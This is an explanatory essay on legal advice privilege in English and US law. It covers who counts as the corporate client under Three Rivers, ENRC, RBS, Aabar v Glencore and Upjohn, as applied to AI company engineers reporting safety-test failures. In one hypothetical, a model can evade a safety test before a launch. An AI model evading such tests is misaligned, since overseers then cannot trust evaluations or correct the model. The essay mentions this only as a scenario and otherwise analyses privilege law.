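# Who counts as the corporate client for legal advice privilege in AI companies

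## What does legal advice privilege protect, and why must a company's client be defined?

Legal advice privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from an opponent in a lawsuit, a prosecutor or a regulator, however useful they would be to them. It covers communications made to seek or give legal advice. The US counterpart is attorney-client privilege. When the client is a company rather than one person, courts must decide which of its people speak as the client. English law recognises only a small group authorised to seek and receive the advice, while US federal law extends the privilege to communications with employees much lower in the organisation.

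The difference matters to AI companies because the people who know how a model behaves are mostly the engineers, researchers and evaluators who build and test it, and few of them have authority to instruct lawyers.

Suppose an evaluation engineer at an AI company finds, two days before a release, that the model fails a test on which the company's published safety framework relies. The framework sets out how the company will check for dangerous behaviour. She messages the company's in-house lawyers to tell them. Whether the company could later keep her message out of court depends on rules she probably doesn't know.

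### The candour argument

Privilege sometimes keeps from courts evidence that would have helped them reach the right answer. The usual justification is that it encourages candour. A client who fears that an opponent will read his words aloud in court may disclose only half the facts, and a lawyer who knows only half the facts gives bad advice. Lord Brougham said in 1833 that without privilege a man "would only dare to tell his counsellor half his case". Picken (2026), in *Aabar Holdings S.À.R.L. & Ors v Glencore PLC & Ors*, quoted the passage when he ruled on a privilege dispute between investors and the mining company Glencore. The US Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *Upjohn Company v. United States* (1981), adding that well-informed legal advice helps people to obey the law and so benefits the public as well as the client.

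The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, defended the English rule in Three Rivers (No 6) in 2004. In the extracts in Trans-Lex's *Three Rivers District Council v Bank of England* (2005), Lord Scott conceded that very many clients would tell their lawyers everything with or without the protection, and that judges would sometimes have to decide cases "in ignorance of relevant probative material". He still thought the privilege justified, because some clients would otherwise hold back and because people in a society under the rule of law should be able to consult lawyers free from scrutiny by "the police, the executive, business competitors, inquisitive busybodies or anyone else".

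Candour alone does not explain why lawyers get special treatment. Patients hold things back from doctors too, yet a court can weigh medical confidentiality against the need for evidence, and the need for evidence usually wins. Willink (2005), in *Three Rivers: privilege re-assessed*, observed that several of the classic judicial statements would read just as well with "doctor" in place of "lawyer". For lawyers there is no weighing at all. Unless the client gives up the privilege or a statute expressly overrides it, a valid claim succeeds whatever the needs of the particular case. (Communications made to further a crime or fraud never qualify to begin with.)

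Lord Phillips, who presided over the same dispute in the Court of Appeal, doubted that the protection was necessary where nobody expected a lawsuit. He suggested that, without it, people buying a house or drawing up a will would be unlikely to tell their solicitor any less. According to the Trans-Lex extracts, the Attorney General replied that no one ever knows whether or when they may be sued.

Both sides of that exchange predict how people behave, and the judges argued from experience and principle. The prediction that privilege encourages candour is most convincing for a client who suspects he has done something wrong. It is harder to apply to a company, because the person who has to be candid is often an employee, while the privilege belongs to the company.

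### Litigation privilege, work product and the dominant purpose

English law also recognises litigation privilege, which extends to communications with third parties such as expert witnesses and forensic accountants. Its conditions are stricter, since adversarial litigation must be under way or reasonably in contemplation, and conducting it must be the sole or dominant purpose of the communication.

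In *SFO v. ENRC* (Leveson, Vos and McCombe, 2018), the definition of the client decided whether legal advice privilege applied. ENRC, a mining group, received a whistle-blower's email in December 2010 alleging corruption at a subsidiary in Kazakhstan, and hired lawyers to investigate. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes serious fraud and bribery, later sought the lawyers' notes of about 184 interviews, including some with current and former employees. The Court of Appeal held that legal advice privilege could not cover the notes, because the people interviewed did not count as the client, but that litigation privilege did. Litigation privilege required "a real likelihood rather than a mere possibility" of litigation, and the judges found that ENRC reasonably contemplated a prosecution when it began its investigation in April 2011, four months before the SFO first wrote to it.

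The phrase "dominant purpose" comes from *Waugh v British Railways Board*, a case about a fatal railway collision. Officers of the Board had written a report on the collision both to improve safety and to prepare for a claim. The Board required such a report after every accident, whether or not anyone was likely to sue. The House of Lords held that the report was not privileged because the two purposes carried equal weight. Leveson and his colleagues contrasted that case with one in which insurers had commissioned reports on a suspicious fire. Those reports were privileged because the insurers wanted to know the cause only to decide whether to fight the claim.

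A routine safety evaluation looks much more like the railway report. If a company's framework requires an evaluation of every new model, the company would have produced the results whether or not it expected a lawsuit. An investigation that starts after a clear threat of prosecution may be privileged, as ENRC's was. The trial judge had called that investigation a compliance exercise, but the Court of Appeal answered that the criminal law is the "stick" behind compliance.

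US law has its own protection for litigation material, called work product. Under Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an opponent ordinarily cannot obtain documents that a party or its representative prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial. The opponent may still obtain them by showing that it has a substantial need for them and cannot get their equivalent without undue hardship, but the court must protect the lawyers' mental impressions and legal theories from disclosure.

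Most safety work happens too early for litigation privilege to apply. Technical staff test a model to help decide whether to release it, and at that point there may be no injured user, regulator's letter or threat of a claim. A company already facing suits over the same hazard has a stronger case for privilege, but it still has to show that litigation was the dominant purpose of the particular document.

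Litigation privilege does not always apply, even after a public disaster. After the bank BCCI collapsed in 1991, the government set up an inquiry into how the Bank of England had supervised it. The inquiry was inquisitorial, meaning that it set out to discover what had happened rather than decide between two opposing sides. As Willink explains, the Bank therefore did not claim litigation privilege and relied on legal advice privilege alone. An AI company answering a similar official inquiry would also have only legal advice privilege to rely on, as would an engineer's employer two days before a launch.

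### What the protection covers

Legal advice privilege requires confidentiality and a legal purpose. English courts interpret "legal advice" broadly. It includes advice on "what should prudently and sensibly be done in the relevant legal context", a formula Leveson and colleagues repeat from a 1988 case. It also covers the continuing exchange of information that keeps lawyer and client up to date, even when no single message ends with a request for advice. On that reading, a lawyer's view on whether to postpone a release because of the company's legal exposure would qualify.

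Communications with a lawyer are privileged only if the lawyer is acting as a lawyer. One of the ENRC documents was an email exchange with Beat Ehrensberger, a qualified lawyer who was then the company's head of mergers and acquisitions and later became its general counsel. The trial judge held that he was acting as a "man of business", so the emails were not privileged even if someone had sought and received legal advice in them. The Court of Appeal agreed. Many in-house lawyers at technology companies also hold policy or compliance roles, so some of their communications may not be privileged either.

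Judges have disagreed about whether the dominant-purpose test also applies to legal advice privilege. Leveson and colleagues thought adding it would be "tautologous", because the privilege exists only where somebody is seeking or giving legal advice. The Court of Appeal settled the point in 2020, holding in *Jet2* that the test does apply, and Picken followed that decision. Under the test, if a manager emails a lawyer and four colleagues at once, mainly to collect the colleagues' commercial views, including the lawyer does not make the messages to the colleagues privileged.

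Legal advice privilege protects what a client and lawyer say to each other, but not the underlying facts. Guy Brannan, then head of tax at the law firm Linklaters, explained this in Taxation (2004) when he discussed new duties to disclose tax avoidance schemes. Communications between client and lawyer about a scheme are privileged, but the details of the scheme are facts that the client must disclose. Similarly, when a model fails an evaluation, the score and logs exist before anyone writes to a lawyer, and attaching them to an email does not make them privileged. An opponent can ask for them and can ask an engineer as a witness what the model did, but not what she told counsel about it if that message is privileged.

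The privilege belongs to the company, so an employee who wrote a message has no right to keep it secret, even though they may have the most to lose from its disclosure. Leveson and colleagues discuss a case that followed a fatal accident at work. Soon after the accident, a man acknowledged in a signed statement that health and safety at his company was his responsibility. When he later became the defendant, he tried to exclude the statement by claiming litigation privilege. He failed because no prosecution was in contemplation when he signed it. The court added that any privilege would have belonged to the company, which had not claimed it.

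The company can also waive the privilege, which means losing it through its own conduct, for instance by disclosing the advice or relying on it in court. Companies sometimes do this deliberately. When an English court is asked to approve a deferred prosecution agreement, under which a company accepts penalties and avoids a conviction, it will consider whether the company was willing to share privileged material from its internal investigation. A promise to cooperate is not itself a waiver. ENRC repeatedly told prosecutors that it would be full and frank, but it never agreed to hand over the interview notes and kept its privilege in them. Because the company can waive the privilege, it may one day give a regulator what an engineer wrote to counsel in confidence, without asking her.

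### Why a company's client needs a definition

A company, which the US Supreme Court in *Upjohn* called "an artificial creature of the law", can consult a lawyer only through people. In a small firm this causes little trouble, since the directors usually know the facts and also instruct the solicitor. But Leveson and colleagues pointed out that the information a multinational's lawyers need is unlikely to be in the hands of the board or the people it appoints to take advice. Baroness Hale had already remarked in *Three Rivers (No 6)* on the "particular difficulties" of identifying the client within a large organisation.

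Any definition of the client has drawbacks. If every employee counts, a company could withhold much of what staff write about a dangerous product once they address it to a lawyer and ask for advice. If only a few senior people count, the lawyers must either hear the facts second-hand or collect them in documents that an opponent can later read. The English Court of Appeal chose a narrow definition in *Three Rivers (No 5)* in 2003, while the US Supreme Court had rejected a narrow test in *Upjohn* two decades earlier.

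People who ask "who is the client?" may have any of three different questions in mind, and the answers do not have to match.

- **Whose words to the lawyer are protected?** This decides whether the company can withhold the engineer's message. It is the point on which English and US federal law divide most sharply.
- **Who may be told the advice?** Once counsel has advised, somebody has to act on the advice, and that person may be a release manager or the engineer herself. English courts are noticeably more relaxed about advice travelling down through a company than about information travelling up to its lawyers. An employee may thus be free to read privileged advice about a problem that she reported in an unprivileged message.
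- **To whom does the lawyer owe duties?** In-house counsel acts for the company. That remains true in the United States even where the engineer's own words are privileged, because she is then speaking for the company's purposes and has not acquired a lawyer of her own.

Employees misunderstand who holds the privilege often enough that American lawyers have a standard warning. Before interviewing an employee, company counsel explains that counsel represents the company, that the privilege belongs to the company, and that the company may waive it. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that these explanations are commonly called "Upjohn warnings" or "corporate Miranda warnings", the second after the caution that US police give to suspects. An engineer who messages counsel on her own initiative before a launch will probably not have heard this warning. If she had approved an earlier, mistaken version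 of the test, her interests and the company's could diverge, and she would need a different lawyer to advise her about it.

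## Whom does English law treat as the client?

Under English law, the client consists only of the people a company has authorised to seek and receive legal advice on its behalf (the "client group"). The law treats any other employee as an outsider, so legal advice privilege does not cover what they tell the company's lawyers, even if the lawyers asked for it and the employee's manager told them to answer. This narrow test comes from the Court of Appeal's 2003 decision in *Three Rivers (No 5)*. Two later panels of the same court said they would rather not have followed it, but they had to because only the Supreme Court can overrule it.

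### The Bank of England's documents

When the inquiry into BCCI's collapse began, the Governor of the Bank of England appointed three officials to handle all the Bank's dealings with the inquiry. They and their assistants became known as the Bingham Inquiry Unit, after the judge who led the inquiry. The Bank retained the solicitors Freshfields, and one of the Unit's main jobs was to prepare information and instructions for them. Freshfields and the barristers they hired advised on everything the Bank sent to the inquiry, apart from routine administration.

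Bingham's report came out in October 1992. The next year, BCCI's liquidators and 6,231 people who said they had deposited money with BCCI sued the Bank. *Three Rivers (No 6)* (Scott, Rodger and colleagues, 2004) explained that a statute protected the Bank unless it had acted in bad faith. Bad faith is hard to prove, so the claimants wanted as many of the Bank's documents as they could get, including what its staff had written for the inquiry.

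Much of that material came from people outside the Unit. The claimants asked for four kinds of document:

- documents that Bank employees prepared for Freshfields and that Freshfields received
- documents that employees prepared mainly so that the Bank could get legal advice, but that never went to Freshfields
- documents that did go to Freshfields, although employees had not prepared them mainly for legal advice
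- documents by people who had since left the Bank.

They did not ask for anything that had passed between the Unit and Freshfields, because they accepted that it was privileged.

Mr Justice Tomlinson ruled for the Bank in December 2002. He held that a document was privileged if the dominant purpose of its author, or of whoever had ordered it, was to obtain legal advice, no matter which employee had written it. He didn't think his approach was new. Organisations had probably been claiming privilege for this sort of material for years without anyone challenging them. In February 2003 he extended the ruling to former officials, since what they knew about the supervision of BCCI was confidential to the Bank.

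In April 2003 the Court of Appeal reversed him on all four categories. Lord Justice Longmore, who gave the judgment, relied on two Victorian cases. In *Anderson v Bank of British Columbia* (1876), a bank facing a threatened claim over an account in Oregon had cabled its branch manager there for the details, and the court held that his reply was not privileged. In *Wheeler v Le Marchant* (1881), Lord Justice Cotton said that a representative is treated as the client if the client employs him to obtain the solicitor's advice, but not if the client employs him to do other work, even if he writes to the solicitor about that work.

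Longmore concluded from the cases that information from an employee is not privileged. Information from an outside agent is not privileged, and *Anderson* showed that an employee is no different from an outside agent. The Bank's barrister objected that a corporation can act only through its employees. Longmore agreed but thought this made no difference. He said it might be pure chance whether a solicitor learned a fact from an employee or a contractor, and he did not want privilege to depend on that.

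The barrister then asked whether a note of the Governor's own memories of supervising BCCI would be privileged if he had written it for the Unit to pass to Freshfields. Longmore thought it would not, because Freshfields' client for the inquiry was the Unit and not "any single officer however eminent he or she may be".

The court's second reason for ordering disclosure was that the staff had prepared the material mainly to present facts to the inquiry, not to get advice on them. Willink points out that the court had heard no specific argument on this reason and did not need it to reach its decision. The House of Lords refused the Bank permission to appeal.

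### What the case decided

Lawyers have argued about *Three Rivers (No 5)* ever since, and the main argument concerns the word "authorised".

On the more generous reading, the decision depended on an unusual arrangement in which the Bank had made the Unit its only channel to Freshfields, so no other employee had authority to speak to the solicitors. A company could then give its staff that authority and claim privilege for what they told the solicitors. Singapore's Court of Appeal read the case this way in 2007. On the stricter reading, the employee must have authority to seek and receive the advice, not just permission to speak to the lawyers.

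The difference matters for an engineer who has permission to speak to counsel but no authority to instruct them. If counsel asks her to explain a failed safety test, her answer is privileged on the generous reading but not on the strict one.

A second privilege dispute from the same litigation reached the House of Lords in 2004. The Law Society and others asked the judges to say when an employee speaks as the client, but the judges declined. Lord Scott said that opposite answers were "eminently arguable", that there was little English authority, and that nothing the judges said would bind lower courts, because the appeal was about a different point. Lord Carswell added that nobody should take him to have approved the 2003 decision.

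Lord Carswell also described that decision in a way that became important much later. In his view, its conclusions "did not turn so much on the identity of the authors" as on the more general point that legal advice privilege covers only communications made, or intended to be made, between client and lawyer, and documents that record them.

### Interview notes in the RBS litigation

Hildyard (2016), in *The RBS Rights Issue Litigation*, had to choose between the two readings. Investors who had bought shares in the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008 were suing over the prospectus and wanted the interview notes from two internal investigations. RBS had run one, Project Mortar, in response to two subpoenas from the US Securities and Exchange Commission about its exposure to sub-prime lending. The other concerned allegations by a former employee, Victor Hong. The bank had interviewed 124 people at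 various levels of seniority, most of them through its lawyers. It had authorised them all to take part and told them that the notes would stay confidential and that "attorney-client privilege" would apply.

RBS accepted that *Three Rivers (No 5)* bound the judge but tried to distinguish it. The Bank of England's documents had gone from one employee to another, whereas RBS's employees had mostly talked directly to its lawyers, with RBS's permission. RBS's barrister argued that when an authorised employee speaks to the solicitor, the conversation is itself a lawyer-client communication, not preparation for one.

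Hildyard called the argument cogent but rejected it. An employee does not become the client merely because the company has authorised her to communicate with its lawyer. In a passage that Picken later quoted, Hildyard held that the interviewees were "providers of information as employees and not clients". The lawyers had been collecting facts so that others at RBS could take advice, and it made no difference that they did so in person. The assurance that RBS gave its interviewees therefore had no effect under English legal advice privilege.

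The ruling distinguishes between senders, not between facts and requests for advice. Hildyard made clear that the client can give its lawyer bare facts under privilege. If a director with authority to instruct counsel writes "the model failed the test on Tuesday", the message can be privileged, but the same sentence from the engineer who ran the test is not.

Hildyard himself thought that the criticisms of *Three Rivers (No 5)* had force and that the Supreme Court might have to reconsider it. Clifford Chance's *Legal advice privilege* (2016) objected that he had given the case its broadest and "least commercial" interpretation. RBS had said it would appeal directly to the Supreme Court, but Burrell and Feldberg's *No Appeal Against High Court Ruling* (2017) reported that it did not.

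### What the Court of Appeal said in ENRC

*SFO v ENRC* reached the Court of Appeal in 2018. Litigation privilege protected ENRC's interview notes, so the court did not strictly need to decide who the client was. It still gave its view after hearing full argument on the question, including from the Law Society.

ENRC argued, much as RBS had, that an employee's authority to give the lawyers information should be enough. Leveson and colleagues agreed with Hildyard about what the 2003 case meant. They accepted that the earlier court could have decided it simply on the ground that the Unit was the client and other people had written the documents, but Longmore had reasoned differently. He had treated employees and agents alike, so an employee could speak as the client only if the company had specifically tasked her with seeking and receiving advice.

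After stating the rule, the judges explained why they disliked it. The Victorian cases dated from a time when courts were only beginning to distinguish litigation privilege from legal advice privilege, so the judges thought a close analysis of those cases should not settle the matter. They considered the purpose of the privilege more important.

The judges' main argument was that the rule treats large and small companies differently. A multinational's lawyers can't collect the facts under privilege because the employees who know them are well below the board, while a small company's director can tell the solicitor what he knows. They thought the rule should be "equally applicable to all clients, whatever their size or reach".

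The judges considered whether a subsidiary could get round the problem by instructing its own lawyers to collect the facts from its own people. They thought this would not always work, because a parent company may be at odds with its subsidiary and need its own advice. They also agreed with the Law Society that England had fallen out of step with other common law countries. The United States had taken the opposite approach in *Upjohn*, and courts in Singapore and Hong Kong had declined to follow the English test. The judges would have departed from *Three Rivers (No 5)* if they had been free to do so.

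The judges were less sympathetic to ENRC's argument that a former employee may know just as much as a current one. They said a former employee is "in all respects equivalent to a third party", however desirable it might be to protect what she says. If an AI company's counsel interview an engineer only after she has resigned, legal advice privilege does not cover her answers. Counsel could claim privilege only if there were a reasonable prospect of litigation.

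Lawyers' working papers can be privileged in their own right, but ENRC's trial judge held that an interview note qualifies only if it would reveal the tenor of the lawyer's advice. The Court of Appeal left that point open too, because it thought the Supreme Court should deal with it. For now, a note that reveals what the lawyer was thinking has a better chance of being privileged than a plain record of the interviewee's answers.

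Two years later, in *Jet2*, a case about emails to several recipients, another panel of the Court of Appeal agreed with the criticism. Lord Justice Hickinbottom, in passages Picken quotes, added the practical objection that whoever instructs the lawyers must make sure the instructions are right, which may mean asking junior staff who understand the subject. He thought the exchanges in which a company settles its instructions must be privileged, and could not see how *Three Rivers (No 5)* quite allowed for that.

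### The case for a narrow client

There are respectable arguments for the narrow test, even though many senior judges oppose it and it can look like an accident preserved only by precedent. Some of these arguments survive the criticism in ENRC.

A narrow definition of the client lets more evidence reach the court. In *Three Rivers (No 5)* the parties agreed that some of the documents could be highly relevant, and Longmore gave the example of the first memorandum by an official closely involved in supervising BCCI. A wider privilege would have kept that memorandum from the court, although an opponent could still have tried to prove the facts by calling the official as a witness. But his evidence ten years later, during a lawsuit, may be a poor substitute for what he wrote when the inquiry first asked.

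Stewarts, a law firm that later acted for some of the investors suing Glencore, defended the RBS ruling on similar grounds, saying it balanced privilege against access to information. The firm also relayed reports that other firms were telling corporate clients not to let lawyers take notes at meetings. If companies follow that advice, some of the extra evidence will never exist. The reports are second-hand, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit would be lost.

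The judges in ENRC quoted Lord Scott's concession that privilege can leave a court without relevant evidence, but they did not ask how much more evidence their preferred rule would keep out. It could be a lot in a case about a dangerous product, where engineers' reports to counsel may be the frankest documents that exist.

Another argument is that most employees are witnesses. A passer-by who sees an accident does not become the client by describing it to the client's solicitor, and an engineer who watched a test fail may seem no different. This partly answers the complaint about company size, because the same rule applies even in a ten-person firm, where what a technician tells the solicitor is unprivileged unless the firm has put her in charge of taking legal advice. The rule affects large companies more because a smaller share of the people who know the relevant facts also instruct lawyers.

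*Anderson*, however, shows the limits of the comparison with a passer-by. Lord Justice Mellish said there that the law treats what an agent knows about his work for his principal as the principal's own knowledge. He was explaining why an opponent was entitled to see the agent's report. But if an engineer's knowledge of the model is the company's knowledge, then when she explains the model to the company's lawyer, it looks very much as if the company is explaining it. The same is not true of a passer-by, so ENRC's judges have the better argument on this point.

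Longmore also wanted a clear boundary, so that courts would not have to spend time deciding whether someone was an employee or a contractor. That question would arise at an AI company that uses outside testers alongside its own staff. Under his rule, courts must instead decide whom the company has tasked with taking legal advice. This is easy to decide for a junior evaluator or for the executive who signs the lawyers' engagement letter, but much harder for a head of safety who occasionally consults counsel without anyone having formally given her the job. Passmore's textbook on privilege, which Picken quotes, says that the 2003 decision has left English law "wrapped in uncertainty".

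A final objection to a wider rule is that companies would send all their bad news through the legal department. This objection was stronger in 2003 than it is now, because *Jet2* has since confirmed that the dominant-purpose test applies to legal advice privilege, so copying in a lawyer achieves little. Even Tomlinson, who applied a purpose test alone, said that the Bank had satisfied it for so many documents only because of "somewhat unusual facts" and exceptionally cogent evidence.

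On balance, the narrow test is hard to defend as an account of who speaks for a company, but someone who cares mostly about limiting what companies can withhold from a court may reasonably want to keep it.

### Aabar v Glencore

The latest important ruling came in April 2026, in the investors' claim against Glencore. It concerned intra-client documents, which members of the client group write for themselves or send to one another with no lawyer involved.

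The dispute began in November 2025, when Glencore, whose solicitors were Clifford Chance, told the investors that since April it had been treating *Three Rivers (No 5)* as wrongly decided. It had withheld every communication made for the dominant purpose of seeking or receiving legal advice, whichever employee had written it. After the investors objected, Glencore abandoned this position in January 2026, handed over 885 withheld documents and produced another 290 afresh. It continued to withhold exchanges within the client group.

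The investors argued that privilege covers communications between client and lawyer, which these documents were not. They accepted that it also covers documents that reveal the substance of what passed between the group and a lawyer, and documents that someone meant to send to a lawyer but never did.

Picken ruled for Glencore. He held first that *Three Rivers (No 5)* did not prevent him from doing so, because the argument in that case had been about employees outside the Unit. The 2003 order also seems to have covered some of the Unit's own internal papers, but Picken reasoned that it could not settle the point because nobody had argued about those papers and neither court had discussed them.

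Picken then reasoned from principle. A client might write himself notes on the eve of his first meeting with a solicitor, or a member of the client group who cannot attend the meeting might email her thoughts to a colleague who can. Neither document is meant for the lawyer, but both exist only because the client is about to seek advice. A lawyer's working papers are privileged, and Picken saw no reason to treat the client's differently. He concluded that an intra-client document is privileged if its dominant purpose is to seek legal advice. Hart, Henschen and colleagues (2026) note in *Welcome clarification on the scope of legal advice privilege* that such a document can qualify even before the company has engaged a lawyer.

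The argument from principle is persuasive, but Picken's reading of the earlier cases is more open to attack. The investors relied on Lord Carswell's statement that the 2003 decision depended less on who wrote the documents than on the need for a communication between client and lawyer. Picken set out that passage among their submissions, but did not return to it when he went through the House of Lords' speeches. He also drew support from a sentence in *Jet2* that the investors put down to "infelicitous drafting". Stephenson Harwood's *Legal Advice Privilege* says the ruling arguably re-characterises the traditional view. A single High Court judge made the ruling, and the Court of Appeal could take a different view. Smith and Brain (2026), writing for the law firm DAC Beachcroft two months later, treated it as the current position.

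*Aabar* extends privilege to more of what people in the client group write to each other, but it does not add anyone to the group. Brick Court Chambers' *Commercial Court judgment on legal advice privilege and Three Rivers (No. 5)* (2026), a note from the chambers of Glencore's barristers, says the judgment does not directly address which employees count as the client, and that this question still awaits the Supreme Court. Two executives working out what to ask counsel about a failed evaluation can now do so under privilege. The engineer's email telling them about the failure is as exposed as before, and so is the executives' own exchange if their main reason for writing was to decide whether to release the model.

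### Finding the client group in a London laboratory

No statute or register lists a company's client group. If an opponent challenges a claim to privilege, the company has to show who was in the group at the time, and a court will look at what the company had actually asked people to do. According to Passmore's textbook, the usual candidates are the board, a board sub-committee, a steering group, or other identifiable people whom the company has expressly charged with seeking advice.

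A senior title does not by itself make someone part of the client group, as the example of the Governor shows. Membership can depend on the matter, since the Bingham Inquiry Unit was Freshfields' client for the inquiry and not for everything the Bank did. A company does not need a special committee. Hildyard thought requiring one would be absurd, and the investors in RBS had never suggested it. They did argue that the client must be "a small number of identified company employees". Hildyard agreed that companies usually give the job of dealing with lawyers to a few people, but he did not think this helped decide how far the privilege extends.

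The law sets no maximum, so an AI company might try to authorise all its researchers to seek and receive legal advice on its behalf. None of the English judgments described here deals with such a blanket authorisation, but a court would probably want to see that the authority was real. A researcher who has never sought or received advice from counsel and only answers counsel's questions looks like the people RBS interviewed, whatever a staff policy says about her. Authorising a few technical people for a particular decision seems much safer. For example, a company preparing a release could put its head of evaluations in the group for that release, record this in writing, and have her both brief counsel and receive the advice.

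Suppose a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory headquartered in London, finds before a launch that a model can evade a safety test. Suppose also that nobody yet expects litigation, but the related documents later become relevant to a claim in an English court, and that the laboratory has put its head of safety and one other executive in the client group for the launch.

| Document | Does legal advice privilege apply? | Main authority |
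|---|---|---|
| The researcher's message to in-house counsel reporting the result | No | *Three Rivers (No 5)*, as Leveson and colleagues read it |
| Counsel's notes of an interview with the researcher | No, unless they would betray the tenor of counsel's advice | Hildyard; the working-papers point remains open |
| The researcher's memo to the head of safety, for use in briefing counsel | No | *Three Rivers (No 5)* |
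| The head of safety's own briefing to counsel, asking for advice | Yes | *Three Rivers (No 5)* |
| Notes between the head of safety and the executive on what to ask counsel | Yes, if seeking advice is their dominant purpose | Picken |
| A former researcher's answers to counsel's questions | No | Leveson and colleagues |

The same finding can appear in all six documents, but only two are clearly privileged, and both come from people who did not run the test. If the head of safety misunderstands what the researcher found, counsel will base their advice on her mistake. Counsel can check with the researcher, but that creates a record that an opponent may be able to read.

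A laboratory that belongs to a larger group of companies may have different lawyers from its parent, and a person authorised to take advice for the laboratory is not automatically authorised to take it for the parent. Before a researcher's manager briefs anyone, she would need to know which company's lawyers she is talking to and whether that company has authorised her to instruct them.

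## Whom does US law treat as the client?

US federal courts can treat what an employee of any rank tells a company's lawyers as a communication from the client, if the lawyers need the information to advise the company. The employee doesn't have to be someone who instructs the lawyers or decides what to do with their advice. The US Supreme Court took this approach in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) but declined to define its exact limits. The employees in that case spoke to counsel because their superiors told them to, so it is less clear whether the same rule applies when an engineer raises a problem on her own initiative.

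### The control-group test

A federal trial court in Pennsylvania set out the control-group test in 1962, in *Philadelphia v. Westinghouse Electric Corp.* Under the test, the privilege covers what an employee tells the lawyer only if the employee, of whatever rank, can control the company's decision on the lawyer's advice or "take a substantial part" in it. The judge reasoned that such an employee "is (or personifies) the corporation", so the corporation itself is seeking the advice when he speaks.

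An individual client hears legal advice and decides what to do about it. In a company, senior managers do this, so the court of appeals in *Upjohn* considered them the client. It also feared that a wider privilege would give senior managers more reason to ignore unpleasant facts and would spread too broad a "zone of silence" over corporate affairs.

A control group differs slightly from an English client group because membership depends on influence over what the company does next rather than on authority to seek and receive legal advice. A head of research who helps decide whether to postpone a model's release could belong to the control group without ever having instructed a lawyer.

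Courts never made clear how much influence put an employee in the control group, and their rulings on research managers were inconsistent. In 1967, one court included the managers and assistant managers of a research and development department. Two years later, another court excluded two directors of research and even a vice president for production and research. An AI laboratory would have struggled to predict from those rulings which of its research leads could speak to counsel under privilege.

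### Upjohn's questionnaires

Upjohn made and sold drugs in the United States and abroad. In January 1976, independent accountants found that one of its foreign subsidiaries had made payments to, or for the benefit of, foreign officials to win government business. The accountants told Gerard Thomas, who had been Upjohn's general counsel for 20 years. After Thomas consulted outside lawyers and the chairman, the company decided to investigate.

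The lawyers wrote a questionnaire, which went to "All Foreign General and Area Managers" under the chairman's signature. The covering letter said the chairman had asked Thomas, "the company's General Counsel", to find out the nature and size of any payments. Managers were to treat the matter as "highly confidential", discuss it only with colleagues who might help them answer, and reply directly to Thomas. He and the outside lawyers also interviewed the managers and some 33 other officers and employees.

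In March, Upjohn voluntarily reported some of the payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission and sent a copy of its report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS then demanded the completed questionnaires and the interview notes, and Upjohn refused to hand them over. The court of appeals applied the control-group test and sent the case back to the trial court to decide who belonged to the group. The Supreme Court took the case before the trial court did so, and all nine justices rejected the test.

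The privilege exists both so that lawyers can give advice and so that they can learn the facts they need to give it. Justice Rehnquist, who wrote the opinion, thought the control-group test served only the first purpose. An individual client both supplies the facts and acts on the advice, but in a company different people often do these things. Middle-ranking and junior employees can "embroil the corporation in serious legal difficulties", and they then know what happened. Under the control-group test, counsel must either interview them without privilege or interview only executives, who may not know the answer.

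The government replied that companies would consult lawyers anyway, because they want to avoid liability. Rehnquist answered that the investigations would be shallower. He added that the same argument would defeat the privilege for individuals, who get it even though they too have good reason to be frank with their lawyers about a legal problem. He also complained that the test was hard to apply, when client and lawyer need to know in advance whether a conversation will be privileged. An uncertain privilege, he wrote, is "little better than no privilege at all".

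Rehnquist answered the fear of a "zone of silence" by pointing out that the government could still question the employees about what they knew. Upjohn had given the IRS a list of them, and the IRS had already interviewed about 25. He concluded that the privilege left an opponent in "no worse position than if the communications had never taken place".

This answer is only partly convincing, because it holds only if the employee would have written nothing without the privilege. That may be true of a manager who has paid a bribe. But an evaluation engineer worried about a release may well write to counsel whether or not her message is privileged. In that case, the privilege deprives an opponent of a document that would have existed anyway, and her later testimony may be a poor substitute, as with the Bank of England's officials.

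### What the Court relied on, and the rule it would not state

The Court did not replace the control-group test with another test. It listed the circumstances that made Upjohn's communications privileged:

- Employees made them to company counsel, who was acting as counsel.
- The employees spoke at the direction of their superiors, so that the company could get legal advice.
- Counsel needed information that senior management did not have.
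- The subject fell within the employees' duties.
- The employees knew well enough that the company wanted the answers for legal advice.
- The company treated the communications as confidential when they were made and had kept them so.

Rehnquist did not say whether all of these are necessary or how a court should weigh the others if one is missing. He wrote that the Court decided "concrete cases and not abstract propositions of law". Congress had meant judges to develop privilege case by case, and he accepted that this might "to some slight extent undermine desirable certainty".

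Chief Justice Burger agreed with the result but thought the Court should have set a general rule, since it had itself said that people must be able to predict whether the privilege applies. Under his proposed rule, a communication would be privileged "at least when" an employee or former employee speaks to a lawyer at management's direction about conduct within the scope of their job. Management must have authorised the lawyer to look into the subject, and the lawyer must want the information for a legal purpose, such as assessing the consequences of what the employee did.

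The Court's caution left it unclear whether privilege covers former employees. Seven of the 86 people counsel interviewed had already left Upjohn. Burger's rule would have covered them, but the majority declined to decide the question because the lower courts had not considered it. A US company therefore cannot tell from *Upjohn* whether privilege covers its lawyers' interview with an evaluator who has just resigned, whereas English law clearly treats a former employee as a third party.

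Lower courts have since disagreed about how strictly to read the list. McGuireWoods' *Court Strictly Applies Upjohn Standard* describes a 2005 case in which Bank of America employees sent completed questionnaires to the bank's lawyers, much as Upjohn's managers had. A federal court in Virginia refused to treat the answers as privileged because it was not satisfied with what the bank had told the employees. In 2014, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. was less strict in a case about the defence contractor KBR. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a company need not use "magic words" with its employees, Courthouse News reported.

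### When the employee speaks first

Most of the circumstances on the Court's list apply to the engineer who messages counsel two days before a launch, but no superior told her to write. She is an employee writing to company counsel about a test she runs as part of her job, and nobody above her knows the result yet. The message is confidential if she sends it only to the lawyers.

An older test would have counted heavily against her. In *Harper & Row v. Decker* (1970), another federal appeals court had extended the privilege beyond the control group, but only to employees who spoke "at the direction of [their] superiors" (New York Legal Ethics' *Chief Justice Rehnquist & Attorney-Client Privilege* discusses this wording). In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court mentioned direction as one of the facts but did not make it a condition. Burger's "at least when" also leaves room for other cases, and he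 wrote that other communications between employees and counsel "may indeed be privileged".

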